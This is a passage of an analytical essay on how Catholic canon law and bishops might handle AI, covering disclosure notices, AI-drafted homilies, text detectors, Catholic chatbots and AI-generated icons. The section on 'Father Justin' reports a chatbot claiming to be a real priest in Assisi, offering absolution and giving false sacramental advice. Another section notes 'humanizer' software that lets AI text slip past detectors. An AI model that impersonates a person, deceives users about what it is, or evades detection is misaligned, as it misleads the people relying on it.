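News readers react in a similar way. Toff and Simon (2025), in *Or They Could Just Not Use It?*, showed AI-generated news articles to 1,483 Americans, with and without an AI label. Readers found the labelled articles less trustworthy, although they did not rate them as less accurate or fair. The drop was concentrated among people who already trusted the news most and knew most about journalism. If Catholics react the same way, the label would reduce trust most among a diocese's most loyal readers.

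Both studies also provide evidence against the objection. In one of Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it. A diocese that keeps quiet therefore retains more trust only as long as nobody finds out, and in an office where several employees share a chatbot account, somebody may well talk. Toff and Simon found that the loss of trust largely disappeared when the article listed its sources. A diocese can easily do that by linking to the enrolment reports.

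Part of the problem may be that readers take the label to mean more than it does. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested labels on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The AI label made readers doubt both true and false headlines, even those written by humans, though the effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Readers assumed that AI had written the labeled headlines without human supervision. Labeling the school statement only "AI" would therefore mislead many parents about how it was written.

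None of the three studies tested Church documents. People may hold a bishop to a higher standard than a newspaper, so the loss could be larger, or they may give him credit for honesty. A diocese could test this fairly easily by sending two versions of a newsletter to randomly chosen parishioners and asking both groups the same questions.

Readers may also stop noticing a label that appears on everything. This is a strong argument against the strict rule, and also against a lenient one if Church offices label every text to be safe. The best protection is a disclosure threshold that staff can apply without asking a lawyer.

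### What the notice should contain

A sensible rule would require a notice when AI wrote a substantial part of the published text, when nobody competent checked an AI translation or summary, or when a recording or picture imitates a real person's voice or face. Using AI for spelling correction or research would need no notice, provided a person had checked the facts. The school statement would probably need a notice for its English text, since about half of the AI draft remained, and would certainly need one for the Spanish. This rule is stricter than Article 50 for text that someone has reviewed, but it is simple enough for a parish secretary to remember.

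The notice should explain in a sentence how AI was used. For example, a parent who reads "The communications office wrote this statement with the help of AI and checked it against the diocese's school reports" learns what the AI did and why she can rely on the figures. On the Spanish version, the office could write, in Spanish, that software translated the text and that the English is authoritative. Pictures and short posts have less room. The European Commission has published three free icons for them, including a basic one and one for "Fully AI-Generated" content, according to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026). Many Europeans may come to recognise these icons, so they would serve better than the letters "IA".

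Readers should see the notice before or as they read, so it belongs at the top of an article, not in the website's terms of use. The European Commission says the same, and adds that a notice at the start of a video is not enough if viewers are likely to join later. Given the Traoré video, Church media would be wise to put the notice in the picture itself, where it is harder to remove.

Someone also has to answer for mistakes. If the statement gives the wrong closing date, parents need a person to call, and the office should not blame software it chose to use. For texts with legal effect, canon 474 already specifies who signs. Press statements and web pages often have no signature, so the rule should require each office to name an editor responsible for them. The rule should also cover outside agencies. Under the EU guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding how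 the agency uses AI does not count as the deployer, but a diocese should not be able to avoid its own rule by hiring a press agency.

When a notice is missing, the office should usually add it, record the date of the change and tell everyone to whom it sent the original. The document should remain valid. If a missing notice could void a decree, a priest who opposed his transfer would have a reason to request the chancery's chatbot logs. A bishop could treat repeated or deliberate concealment as he would any other dishonesty by staff.

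## Preaching and pastoral care

A diocese can print a notice about AI at the top of a press statement, but a homily, the talk a priest or deacon gives after the Gospel reading at Mass, has no obvious place for one. Most of the congregation never see a written text, and some preachers don't write one. A rule on AI in preaching therefore has to cover how preachers prepare in private.

### Leo's advice to the priests of Rome

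Leo raised the subject on 19 February 2026, when he met the clergy of his diocese, Rome. After a public speech, he took questions from four priests. *Pope tells priests to use their brains, not AI, to write homilies* (Mancini, 2026) reports that this part was private and off camera, but the transcript is in the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* (2026).

One priest asked how to preach the Gospel in a city where religion is losing its place. Leo answered that a priest must first get to know the people he serves, then added in passing, "I invite you to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence". He said that the brain, like a muscle, weakens without use, and that a true homily shares the faith, which AI can never do. He also said that parishioners want to see the priest's own faith and his experience of Christ.

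Leo's remark was advice and has no legal force. Under canon 772, preachers must follow the norms of their diocesan bishop, so Leo, as bishop of Rome, could have bound the priests in the room by issuing a norm for the diocese. He could also have legislated for the whole Church. Instead he made an invitation in a question-and-answer session, so a Roman priest who asked a chatbot for a homily the following Sunday broke no law. Mancini's headline makes the remark sound more like an order than the transcript does.

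The advice is also broader than most rules would be, because Leo said "prepare" rather than "write". His first reason could count against using AI for research, since looking things up is part of the exercise. Later in the same meeting, he complained about a priest who had told him he hadn't opened a book since the seminary. His second reason counts only against letting software supply what the preacher says he believes. Leo did not say which uses of AI he would allow.

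### Canon 767 and the human author

Lay people may sometimes preach in a church, but Canon 767 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* reserves the homily at Mass to a priest or deacon. Catholic Answers' *Can a lay pastoral coordinator give a homily?* quotes the Church's instructions for celebrating Mass, which let a priest hand the homily to another priest or to a deacon, "but never to a lay person".

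These rules specify who may give the homily but not who writes it. In 2023 a Protestant church in the Bavarian town of Fürth held a service that ChatGPT had largely written, with avatars on a screen delivering the sermon. A Catholic parish that did this at Mass would break canon 767, because nobody ordained would be preaching. A priest who read the same text aloud would satisfy the canon's wording.

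In *AI homilies highlight the need to expand preaching roles* (2026), Tanya Rybarczyk, who trained in pastoral ministry and feels called to preach, asks why a priest may use the words of a bot, which is "also unordained", when lay people made in God's image may not give the homily. But a chatbot is most comparable to a lay ghostwriter, and canon 767 does not forbid a priest to read a homily that a woman in his parish wrote for him. That would hardly satisfy Rybarczyk, who wants women to preach, not to supply scripts. Still, she has identified a real oddity in canon law, which strictly limits who may give a homily but not who may write it.

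The Pillar proposed revising Book III to require that every homily have a human "principal author", arguing that preaching is something people do. It called preaching an obvious place for Leo to begin because the homily is so closely tied to ordination. Canon 772 already allows a bishop to issue the same rule for his own diocese.

### Four homilies on the woman at the well

On 8 March 2026, less than three weeks after Leo's remark, the Gospel at Mass was the long story of Jesus asking a Samaritan woman for water. A priest could have used AI for that Sunday in at least four ways.

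| What the priest does | Where the message comes from | Who or what writes the words | Is a human the principal author? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks why Jews and Samaritans avoided each other, and what Augustine wrote about the story | The priest | The priest | Yes |
| Asks for an outline and writes the homily from it | Largely the software | The priest | Probably |
| Asks for a full draft and rewrites it | Both | Both | Unclear |
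| Reads out a full draft unchanged | Usually the software | The software | No, if "author" refers to the words |

Using chatbots for research is easy to regulate because the main danger is an invented quotation, from Augustine for example, which the priest can catch by looking up the passage.

A priest who writes a homily from an AI-generated outline chooses the words, but he takes the main points from software rather than from his knowledge of his parishioners. Leo's advice to start from the community would count against this more than against some uses in which AI supplies more of the wording. A priest who decides on his own that his parish needs to hear about loneliness, and then gets AI help with the wording, has arguably done more of a preacher's work than one who writes elegantly about three points from a chatbot.

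A canon lawyer would ask how much of an AI-drafted homily a priest must rewrite. A minimum percentage would be a poor test, because a priest could meet it by changing adjectives. He could also replace the main idea but fall short of the minimum because he kept two-thirds of the sentences.

A priest may have a sympathetic reason to read AI-written text unchanged. Many priests in the United States were born abroad, and one of them might spend an hour dictating his own reflections in Igbo or Vietnamese, ask a language model to turn them into good English, and read the result word for word. The software would have written every English sentence, but the message, the examples and the faith in them would be his. A canon that limited how much of a homily's wording could come from AI would forbid this homily but permit one that a priest wrote from a chatbot's outline.

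The term "principal author" therefore needs a definition before it can go into a code. The code could require the preacher to decide for himself what the homily teaches and to be able to explain and defend it without the text. This would allow research and help with language but rule out reading someone else's reflections as his own, whether a person or a machine wrote them. The Pillar's wording requires only *a* human author, who need not be the preacher.

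### Homilies from books

Priests have preached other people's homilies for most of the Church's history. Augustine approved of the practice in *On Christian Doctrine*, where he wrote that men who speak well but cannot compose do nothing wrong if they memorise and deliver what others have written, provided they do not deceive anyone. In 529 a council at Vaison, in southern Gaul, told deacons to read out homilies of the Church Fathers when the priest was ill. Charlemagne had Paul the Deacon compile a collection of patristic homilies, and around the year 1000 the English monk Ælfric wrote two series for priests to use in their own language. Priests today can subscribe to services that supply a homily for every Sunday.

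A priest who reads out a chatbot's homily exercises his brain as much as earlier priests who read out Ælfric's. But Ælfric answered to his bishop for what he wrote, and because his text was fixed, other people could find and correct its errors. A chatbot writes a new text each time, and the priest may be the only person who ever reads it.

Canon 769 requires preachers to suit Christian doctrine to their listeners and their times. A chatbot can help with this more than a medieval sermon collection can, because it can work the closure of the local factory into a homily. Rybarczyk objects that this reduces a community's pain and hopes to a series of prompts.

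The most useful part of the old practice of preaching other people's sermons is Augustine's condition that the preacher not deceive anyone. A priest can tell the congregation that a homily is by Augustine, and some of them will be pleased, but few priests would want to announce that a chatbot wrote it. If a priest would be embarrassed to tell his parishioners how he prepared a homily, he probably should not have prepared it that way.

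Priests do face real pressure, however. Under canon 767, a priest may not omit the homily at a Sunday Mass with a congregation except for a grave reason, so a priest with three parishes and two funerals that week must still preach. Naomi Sease Carriker, a Lutheran pastor, compared the weekly sermon to "a mini research paper" in Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025). Father Brendan McGuire, a pastor in Silicon Valley, said in America Magazine's *Should priests use A.I. for homily help?* (2026) that if a priest spends no time on his homily, ChatGPT and Claude are "gonna do a better job than you". In *Priests: Please, don't let A.I. write your homilies for you*, Cameli (2026) pleads with priests not to hand over the work and extends the plea to parents, teachers and catechists. Canon 767 sets no minimum length, so a tired priest could instead speak for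 two minutes about one verse.

### How many clergy use AI

The best figures are for Protestants in the United States. In December 2025 the polling firm Barna surveyed 442 Protestant pastors online. According to Barna's *New Research*, 24% wrote or edited sermons with AI, 36% used it for biblical or theological research and 50% for brainstorming. Only 13% said they did not use it at all. Barna says sermon writing with AI has nearly doubled since 2024, but its 2024 figure of 12% counted pastors who felt comfortable using AI to write sermons, whether or not they did so.

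Lifeway Research found less enthusiasm in its survey of Protestant pastors. 10% called themselves regular users of AI and 32% were experimenting with it, while 18% were deliberately avoiding it and 20% were ignoring it. Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) reports these results without giving a sample size. The gap between 13% and 38% of pastors not using AI is probably due partly to differences in the questions. A pastor who once made a poster with AI might tick a box for graphic design and still say he ignores AI.

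Organisations with an interest in church technology report higher numbers. ChurchTechToday reports that 43% of preachers had used AI for sermon preparation in 2024 and 64% in both 2025 and 2026. The Christian Post's *Majority of pastors using AI to prepare sermons* describes another survey, by AiForChurchLeaders.com and a partner. Pastors who answer such surveys are probably keener on AI than other pastors.

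Lifeway found that 44% of Protestant churchgoers saw nothing wrong with a pastor using AI to prepare a sermon, while 43% disagreed. If Catholics are similarly divided, a bishop who permits the practice will displease about as many people as one who forbids it.

There seem to be no comparable figures for Catholic priests. They could use AI more or less than Protestant pastors do, since they usually preach for less time but often preach every day. The Pillar reports that a growing number of Catholics have told it about homilies with the "distinctive rhetorical patois" of AI. Martínez-Bordiú (2026) writes more cautiously in *Preach from the heart, not with AI-generated homilies, priest says* that AI-generated homilies appear to be starting to spread. Parishioners who think they recognise AI may be right, but features such as three-part lists were common in homilies long before ChatGPT's release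 in 2022.

### Can a detector tell?

AI-text detectors are programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Their reputation dates largely from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tried seven of them on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector (Schnell 2026, *Who Wrote This?*). Schnell adds that these results may not hold for current systems.

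Current systems are far better at detecting AI text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors and general AI models on about 36,000 documents. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which sells a leading detector. Pangram's detector flagged none of the 9,687 English texts known for certain to be human-written, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a simple prompt, flagged one. Both caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. A homily that a priest copies from a chatbot and posts unchanged on the parish website would now be fairly easy to identify.

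The problem is texts that mix human and AI work, as most AI-assisted homilies probably do. Desai and colleagues separated a document's ideas from its prose, much as the four homilies above require. Where people had supplied the ideas and AI had written or polished the prose, the best model recognised the AI prose 81% of the time. This group included texts with even very light AI edits, so a correct result could mean only that a priest had used software to tidy his grammar.

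In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and two colleagues at the University of Notre Dame had a language model improve the wording of 642 abstracts of published papers. An earlier version of Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 38% and 49%. The researchers then ran AI-written versions through a "humanizer", a program that disguises machine prose, and more than 96% escaped both detectors. A priest who honestly uses AI to improve his English is therefore at greater risk of being flagged than one who pays to disguise an AI-written homily.

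Theology did worst of the four fields studied. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts in their original form, against 2% in chemistry. Neither detector flagged any original abstract from before ChatGPT, so some of those theologians may have used AI, but nobody can tell from the score which ones did.

Two other papers suggest that detection results depend heavily on how AI use is defined. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives among essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, but the rate rose sharply when the researchers also counted the detectors' "mixed" label as AI use. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) concludes that false positives are still a major challenge and that a detector should suit the particular rule it is used to enforce. A bishop would have to decide what counts as an AI homily before choosing a detector.

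### What a bishop could enforce

Priests in a diocese with 200 parishes give at least 10,400 Sunday homilies a year. If they wrote all of them without AI, a detector with the error rate that Desai and colleagues found for Gemini on their main collection would wrongly flag about one homily a year as AI-written. Gemini flagged 0.5% of newer news articles that Pangram classified as human-written. At that rate, 52 homilies a year would be flagged, although some of the flagged articles may have been written by AI.

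Homilies also differ from all the texts in these tests. The diocese would often have only a livestream transcript, including digressions and interruptions. Many homilies are in Spanish, Polish or Tagalog, but Desai and colleagues measured false alarms only on English texts.

In *The AI Priest of Orange County* (Ruse, 2026), a columnist accuses a California priest of having AI write many of his online columns, based on a score from a checking tool offered by the publishing site Substack. The priest says in a notice on the site that he dictates because of a neuromuscular condition that affects his speech, and that every argument, source and word is his own. Some dictation programs use a language model to clean up what the speaker says, which might produce such a score, but the column doesn't establish whether that happened here. The columnist had already criticised the priest over contraception.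 A diocese that punished priests on this kind of evidence would invite complaints from people who disliked their theology.

Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation, and never relying on a detector alone. For a bishop, this could mean asking a priest to talk through a recent homily, which a priest who chose the message himself can do easily. If a priest has been reading out chatbot texts for months and refuses to stop, canon 764 allows the bishop to restrict his permission to preach. That is a drastic response to a lazy habit in a diocese that is short of priests. Most bishops would achieve more by giving an overworked priest a free afternoon to write.

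### "Father Justin" and the AI Jesus of Lucerne

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot called Father Justin to answer questions about the faith. It appeared as an animated man with a beard and a priest's collar. Users soon reported that it claimed to be a real priest living in Assisi and offered to absolve their sins. Canon law requires water for baptism, but one user reported being told by the chatbot that a parent could baptise a baby in Gatorade in an emergency.

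Catholic Answers presented its chatbot as a priest to convey knowledge and authority and, it said, to show respect for the clergy. Within days it removed the collar and the title, and the chatbot became Justin, a lay theologian. This removed a costume that had misled people about what they were talking to, but it did nothing to correct wrong answers on subjects such as baptism.

The chapel of St Peter in Lucerne, Switzerland, went further that autumn, but more carefully, with *Deus in Machina*, an experimental installation it built with a local university. For about two months, visitors could enter a confessional and talk to an AI Jesus, which appeared as a face on a screen behind the lattice and could converse in about a hundred languages. The organisers told people that this was not confession and asked them not to disclose personal information. They collected about 900 conversations. Of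 the roughly 230 visitors who gave feedback, two-thirds described a spiritual experience, though people who felt nothing may have been less likely to respond.

Marco Schmid, the chapel's theologian, said afterwards that he would not install a talking Jesus permanently because the responsibility would be too great. Placing it inside a confessional also worked against the warnings, because some visitors were likely to confess there.

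### Leo on software that imitates persons

In an interview published in September 2025, Leo told the journalist Elise Ann Allen that somebody had asked him to authorise an avatar of him that anyone could have a personal audience with online. He refused, and said that the pope was high on the list of people who should not be represented by an avatar.

The refusal binds only the person who asked. A company in another country can build a papal chatbot without permission, just as others have made fake videos of the pope. The Holy See declared in 2009 that using the pope's name or image requires its authorisation, but it has to rely on civil courts and internet platforms to enforce this.

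Leo gave his reasons more fully in his January 2026 message on communications. He warned that chatbots simulate relationships by imitating human feelings, which can deceive people, especially vulnerable ones. A chatbot that is always available and affectionate may shape a lonely person's emotions without their noticing. He asked for regulation to protect people from such emotional attachments to chatbots. The Pillar describes the humanlike presentation of language models as one of Leo's main concerns about AI.

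Applied inside the Church, this concern would rule out Father Justin in its original form and probably the Lucerne installation, even with its warnings. It would also count against a chatbot that speaks as Saint Thérèse, even if every sentence came from her letters, because the user would feel that a saint was answering. It would not apply to a search tool that finds the letters.

### Catholic chatbots in 2026

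The best-known Catholic chatbot is Magisterium AI, made by Longbeard. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful* reports that it draws on 27,000 Church documents and that Longbeard claims up to 100,000 users a month. Such chatbots usually search a library for relevant passages, then use a language model to write an answer from them. This makes invented teaching less likely and lets users check the source. The model can still misread a passage, give a papal speech the same weight as a canon, or rely on an outdated text. For example, a chatbot that found the pre-2021 version of canon 230 would wrongly tell a woman that no bishop could install her as a lector.

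Longbeard's chief executive, Matthew Harvey Sanders, made the case for these products in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026). The article appeared in Crux, a news site that Longbeard has sponsored for years. Sanders compares AI to the printing press and says that the Church has an obligation to use it. He also argues that if the tools are banned, people will keep using them through private accounts "that no one in the Church can see or shape". He thinks the Church should not run its teaching on systems it does not control, because whoever owns a system decides what it will say.

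Sanders profits if bishops agree with him, but outside research supports part of his argument. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports on studies of how general AI models handle moral and personal questions. Americans expected religion to come up in 45% to 59% of the answers, depending on the topic, but it came up in 5% to 16%. On grief and loss, the figures were 59% and 16%. The models also showed a strong bias in favour of Catholicism and against atheism and Jehovah's Witnesses, which complicates Sanders' worry about hostile worldviews.

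A mother whose son has killed himself may ask a chatbot at two in the morning whether he is in hell. A general model might offer sympathy and a crisis line without answering her question. A good Catholic model would find the paragraph of the Catechism that tells Catholics not to despair of the salvation of people who take their own lives. That answer is true and merciful, and no priest in her town is awake to give it. But the chatbot cannot come to the funeral or notice later that she has stopped coming to Mass. Its answer should also include the crisis line and her parish's telephone number.

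Sanders lists false affection first among the problems that AI poses for the Church, followed by dependence on outsiders' systems and then forgery. He wants the Inter-Dicasterial Commission to help create a benchmark, a standard set of questions for measuring how faithfully different models present Church teaching. This is a sensible idea, though the company proposing the benchmark would also be evaluated by it. A benchmark would catch the Gatorade answer, but it would be less good at showing how a model responds to someone in despair forty minutes into a conversation.

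### What canon law settles, and what it leaves open

The sacraments set the clearest limit on AI. Under canon 965 of the Code, only a priest can administer the sacrament of penance, and under canon 966 he also needs a permission called a faculty to absolve validly. The absolutions given by the chatbot Father Justin were therefore invalid, and better software would not change that. A person who confesses to a chatbot also loses the protection of the seal of confession, which binds a priest to absolute secrecy. The company running the chatbot may keep the confession as it would any other conversation.

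Canon 1386, in Book VI of the Code of Canon Law, may even apply to saving a chatbot's transcript of a pretend confession. It makes it an offence to use a technical device to record what a penitent or confessor says in a sacramental confession, "real or simulated". The provision was presumably written with hidden microphones in mind, and canon lawyers read penal laws narrowly, so it is doubtful that it covers a chatbot. A developer who plans to save such transcripts should still consult the canon beforehand.

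Advice is different because no canon reserves it to the clergy. Lay people and religious sisters have long given spiritual direction. When Leo urged the priests of Rome to find a spiritual guide, he described someone "who knows you". A chatbot arguably does not fit that description, but Leo was not stating a legal requirement.

The canons on catechesis, or instruction in the faith, offer support both for and against using AI. Canon 779 encourages teachers to use every help and means of communication that seems effective, which would include a chatbot. Canon 780 requires bishops to see that catechists are properly trained, and plainly refers to people. A parish could therefore let a confirmation class put questions to the chatbot Magisterium AI, with a catechist in the room to discuss the answers. Having the teenagers prepare at home with only the chatbot would be harder to justify. Canon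 775 lets the bishop issue norms on catechesis, so he could settle the matter for his diocese.

Bishops also have some power over the content. Canon 823, in the Code's title on books and media, gives them the duty and the right to watch over writings and media, to demand that Catholics submit writings on faith or morals for judgement, and to condemn harmful ones. A bishop could use this canon to warn his people against a chatbot. He could also ask a Catholic developer to submit one for review, but he has no such power over a non-Catholic company.

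Prior approval works poorly for chatbots. A catechism needs the local bishop's approval under canon 827, and a censor reads the text and gives a written opinion. A chatbot only produces its text when somebody asks a question, and it gives the next person a different one. Under canon 829, approval also covers only the original text, not new editions or translations, and a chatbot produces something like a new edition with every answer, in whatever language the user prefers.

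Bishops also have power over the use of the word "Catholic", because canon 216 bars any undertaking from claiming that name without the consent of Church authority. The Archdiocese of Detroit relied on this canon in 2011 against an internet broadcaster called Real Catholic TV, which changed its name the next year. It is unclear whether the canon covers a company that describes its product as "Catholic AI", but a bishop could offer his consent if the company met certain conditions.

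Those conditions would have to apply to the system rather than to each text. A bishop could approve one named version for a year, after theologians had asked it several hundred questions and priests had tried long, difficult conversations with it. The company would have to report any change to the underlying model, give users a way to report wrong answers, and direct people in distress to a human being. The chatbot would not use a priest's title or a saint's voice. Few dioceses could run such tests themselves, so a bishops' conference or the commission in Rome could usefully do this work for all of them.

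## AI-generated sacred images

In August The Pillar reported that many Catholics had noticed more AI-generated sacred images in catechetical material and in worship aids, the leaflets of hymns and prayers that parishes hand out at Mass. It named no parish and gave no figures. Critics call such pictures "AI slop", and The Pillar saw "clearly disparate expectations" between the people who produce the images and those who object to them.

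Parishes use AI even more casually for advertising. The chancellor of the Diocese of Little Rock, Arkansas, told Maraist (2026) that flyers for parish festivals and other gatherings are among the most common uses he sees (*Experts see promise in AI as tool for parish flyers, promotions*). Mim Scholle, a parish volunteer in Northern Virginia, noticed that an advertisement for a women's group showed a cluster of hands piled in one woman's lap. In *AI has no place in the parish bulletin*, Hunter (2026) thinks AI pictures feel different when they promote something sacred, "even if it's just the parish picnic".

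Many image generators learn from millions of captioned pictures. To make a new picture, they start with random dots and remove the randomness in small steps, moving toward an image that fits the user's description. They can produce a convincing Saint Lucy without any record of who she was, and they may give her another saint's emblem. Newer generators draw hands much better, so parishioners will find it harder to tell which pictures are AI-generated.

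Not all the documented cases ended in a dispute. A Catholic church in Durham, North Carolina, displayed an AI-generated Nativity scene last Christmas season. *Putting the "Gen" in Genuflect* (2026), a conference paper about what the display meant to its maker and the community, mentions no complaint in its abstract.

The Little Catholic Box, an American retailer, had the opposite experience with its popular saint trading cards. According to Blaze Media's *A Catholic company was using AI* (2026), the owner had thought AI was the fastest and cheapest way to make them, then found that many of his customers were "adamantly opposed". In June 2026 the company said it would commission human artists, and cited *Magnifica humanitas*. The encyclical does not discuss sacred images, so the company itself concluded that it should use human artists for them. It kept selling the first set of cards, which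 it admitted "honestly bothers us".

### What Leo told artists on 2 October

In early October, newspapers reported that Leo had taken a position on AI art. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Pope Leo urges church to draw line between art, AI* (2026) is a typical headline. It was based on a short speech Leo gave to artists and curators at a meeting organised by the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Some of them had worked on the Holy See's pavilion at the Venice Biennale, and Leo spent much of the speech thanking them.

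The official text, Leo XIV's *To the Artists participating in the Meeting* (2026), contains three sentences on AI and art. Leo said that "we urgently need to distinguish human art from what is produced by machines". He said the difference is "ontological" before it is aesthetic, meaning that it concerns what the thing is, not how it looks. He explained that a machine generates images by statistical calculation from millions of images that other people made, and that algorithms lack "the spark of the human". *Pope Leo says AI lacks the "spark of humanity"* (Scribner, 2026) quotes his post on X, which used nearly the same words.

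Leo gave no instructions in the speech. He did not mention icons, parishes or worship, and the only step he announced was that the Church wishes to renew its alliance with artists. "Distinguish" could mean labelling AI images, keeping them out of churches, or remembering that they are different. If the difference is ontological, as he argued, better software will not remove it, and an AI Nativity without visible errors is no closer to being art than one with them.

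### The icon of Carlo Acutis in Belarus

Archbishop Tadeusz Kondrusiewicz, the retired head of the Catholic Church in Belarus, blessed an AI-generated icon in the town of Novolukoml. It depicts Carlo Acutis, an Italian teenager who built a website about Eucharistic miracles, died of leukaemia in 2006 and became a saint in 2025. In the icon, he holds a rosary and an open laptop. The image imitates a painting and measures 140 by 290 centimetres, according to Лаврентьева (2026), in *Святой в джинсах и с ноутбуком* ("A saint in jeans and with a laptop"). The parish priest thanked a prompt engineer, a designer and a photographer for it. The parish put it in a side altar, over an earlier icon of Mary Magdalene, the church's patron.

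Believers objected online that an AI image cannot be an icon, according to Meduza's *Catholic archbishop in Belarus blesses AI-generated icon of Carlo Acutis* (2026). Meduza looked for similar blessings in other countries and found none. The Christian Post's *Catholic archbishop stirs debate for blessing AI-generated icon* (2026) reports that other critics quoted Leo's statement on art against Archbishop Kondrusiewicz. But Kondrusiewicz had not disobeyed Leo, who had given no order. In his sermon, Kondrusiewicz said he hoped the icon would encourage people to use technology well.

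A Russian Orthodox bishop, Feoktist of Pereslavl, was calmer than many of the Catholics. In RIA Novosti's *Епископ назвал ИИ-икону "литургическим экспериментом"* (2026) ("Bishop calls AI icon a 'liturgical experiment'"), he says he does not know whether the experiment will succeed. He adds that printed icons are now normal, though not long ago many people thought they were not quite proper either.

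### Does a sacred image need a maker who prays?

Eastern Christians have traditionally expected iconographers to pray and fast as they work. In 1551 a Church council in Moscow required them to be humble and devout, and told bishops to supervise them. One modern iconographer, V. S. Kutkovoy, holds that only a painted icon is truly holy, and that photographic reproductions deserve honour but not the veneration that the Second Council of Nicaea prescribed for icons in 787. OrthoChristian's *Wonderworking Reproductions of Icons* reports his view and disputes it. If he is right, an AI image with no painted original has an even weaker claim to veneration than a photograph of an icon.

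Catholic opponents of AI images make a similar argument. Kathleen Carr, president of the Catholic Art Institute, told ChurchPOP that sacred art needs a human imagination and hand, because artists "mirror God by being co-creators". A writer in Crisis Magazine argues that using AI art in prayer or worship offers "artificial worship", though private uses outside prayer may not. The underlying idea is that sacred art is a gift to God. A woman who spends three months painting the Visitation gives up her time and has to decide what Mary's face should express when she meets Elizabeth. A parish can generate the same scene without anyone thinking about Mary for more than a few seconds.

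The best argument for allowing AI-generated sacred images comes from the Second Council of Nicaea. The council taught that the honour paid to an image passes to the person it depicts. It approved images in paint, mosaic and other suitable materials without requiring the painter to have faith, and it rejected the claim that an icon needs a special prayer to become holy. A priest must intend to do what the Church does when he celebrates a sacrament, but an image is not a sacrament, so its maker's lack of such an intention cannot make it invalid.

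Catholics have prayed in front of art made by unbelievers for centuries. The Renaissance painter Perugino had very little religion, according to his biographer Vasari, but nobody has taken down his altarpieces for that reason. In the 1940s a French Dominican, Marie-Alain Couturier, deliberately hired Jewish and Communist artists for a new church at Assy, in the Alps. Catholics also venerate images that they believe no human made, such as Our Lady of Guadalupe in Mexico, but they attribute those images to God, which nobody does with AI-generated ones.

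Christians also venerate copies of sacred images. Pikovsky explains in *The Feast of the Iveron Icon of the Mother of God* that an Orthodox feast celebrates the arrival of a copy of the icon in Moscow in 1648. In 1934, the Polish nun Faustina Kowalska directed a painter as he painted the Divine Mercy image from her visions, somewhat as a user directs an image generator. She wept because the result was not beautiful enough. According to her diary, Jesus told her that the greatness of the image lay in his grace, not in the colour or the brush. The Church does not require Catholics to believe in such private revelations, but millions pray before versions of the image.

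Some Catholics make AI images for a practical reason. Father Timothy Sandquist, an American priest who uses the generator Midjourney, complains in The Catholic Spirit's *Saints come to life through artificial intelligence* that he always sees the same four or five paintings of Thomas Aquinas. He recommends AI images for book covers, websites and talks, which are all outside the liturgy. His collaborator Ahlquist, a teacher, thinks skilful use of AI can produce inspiring sacred art.

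The defenders have the stronger argument about veneration. Someone who prays in front of the Novolukoml image honours Carlo Acutis, whatever software produced it. But that does not mean a parish should display such an image. The Church's instructions for Mass already call for authenticity in church decoration, and a printed imitation of brushwork fits that poorly. Acutis also lived recently enough that many photographs of him exist, so the makers could have used one instead.

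Another objection concerns the artists whose work trained the software. *AI-generated religious imagery prioritizes novelty over God's commandments*, a commentary in the National Catholic Reporter, calls AI devotional images theft. It asks why a parish would hire a Catholic artist when it can have a "slightly similar, albeit wonky" picture for free. The charge of theft would not apply to a generator trained only on licensed pictures, but artists would still lose commissions, and Leo's promised alliance with artists would have to address that loss.

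### The comparison with Marko Rupnik

The Pillar compares the argument over AI images to the one over Marko Rupnik, a Slovenian priest whose workshop made mosaics for churches and shrines around the world, including Lourdes. Many women have accused him of sexual, psychological and spiritual abuse, some of it in connection with his artistic work. The Jesuits expelled him in 2023. The Knights of Columbus, a Catholic fraternal organisation, announced in 2024 that it would cover his mosaics at a shrine in Washington, and Lourdes covered some at its basilica in 2025. *Vatican website removes pictures of artwork created by priest accused of abuse* (Altieri, 2025) reports that his images disappeared from the Holy See's media websites in June 2025 without explanation. About a year earlier, the head of the communications department had strongly defended using them.

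Many Catholics who had prayed in front of the mosaics stopped wanting to after the accusations against their maker became public, even though the mosaics looked the same. The Pillar concludes that how people create sacred art matters to Catholics, and that the quarrel over AI images is unlikely to end without guidance from Church authorities. The first conclusion seems right, but the second is less certain because the Little Catholic Box settled its own dispute in response to its customers.

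Shrines covered Marko Rupnik's mosaics largely because people he was accused of abusing might have to pray beneath them. That objection does not apply to an AI-generated Nativity. The artists whose pictures trained the software may have a grievance, but it is about money and credit.

A rule that requires a human maker would admit all of Rupnik's mosaics, since a priest designed them and meant them as theology. His case therefore does not support such a rule. If anything, it is a reason not to judge sacred art by how holy the artist seems, because parishioners can rarely know whether he is holy.

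### Canons 1188 and 1216

The Code of Canon Law has few rules on sacred images and none on who or what may make them. Canon 1188 keeps the practice of displaying them in churches for the faithful to venerate, but they must be moderate in number and suitably arranged so that they do not confuse people or encourage unsound devotion. Canon 1216 requires a parish building or repairing a church to take expert advice and follow the principles of liturgy and sacred art.

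Both canons could apply to an altarpiece, but neither covers a picture in a leaflet or on a website. A critic in Novolukoml could argue under canon 1188 that an image is confusing people if some parishioners refuse to pray before it. The complaint would have to go to the bishop of Vitebsk, whose diocese includes the town, because a retired archbishop's blessing is not a decision by the diocesan bishop.

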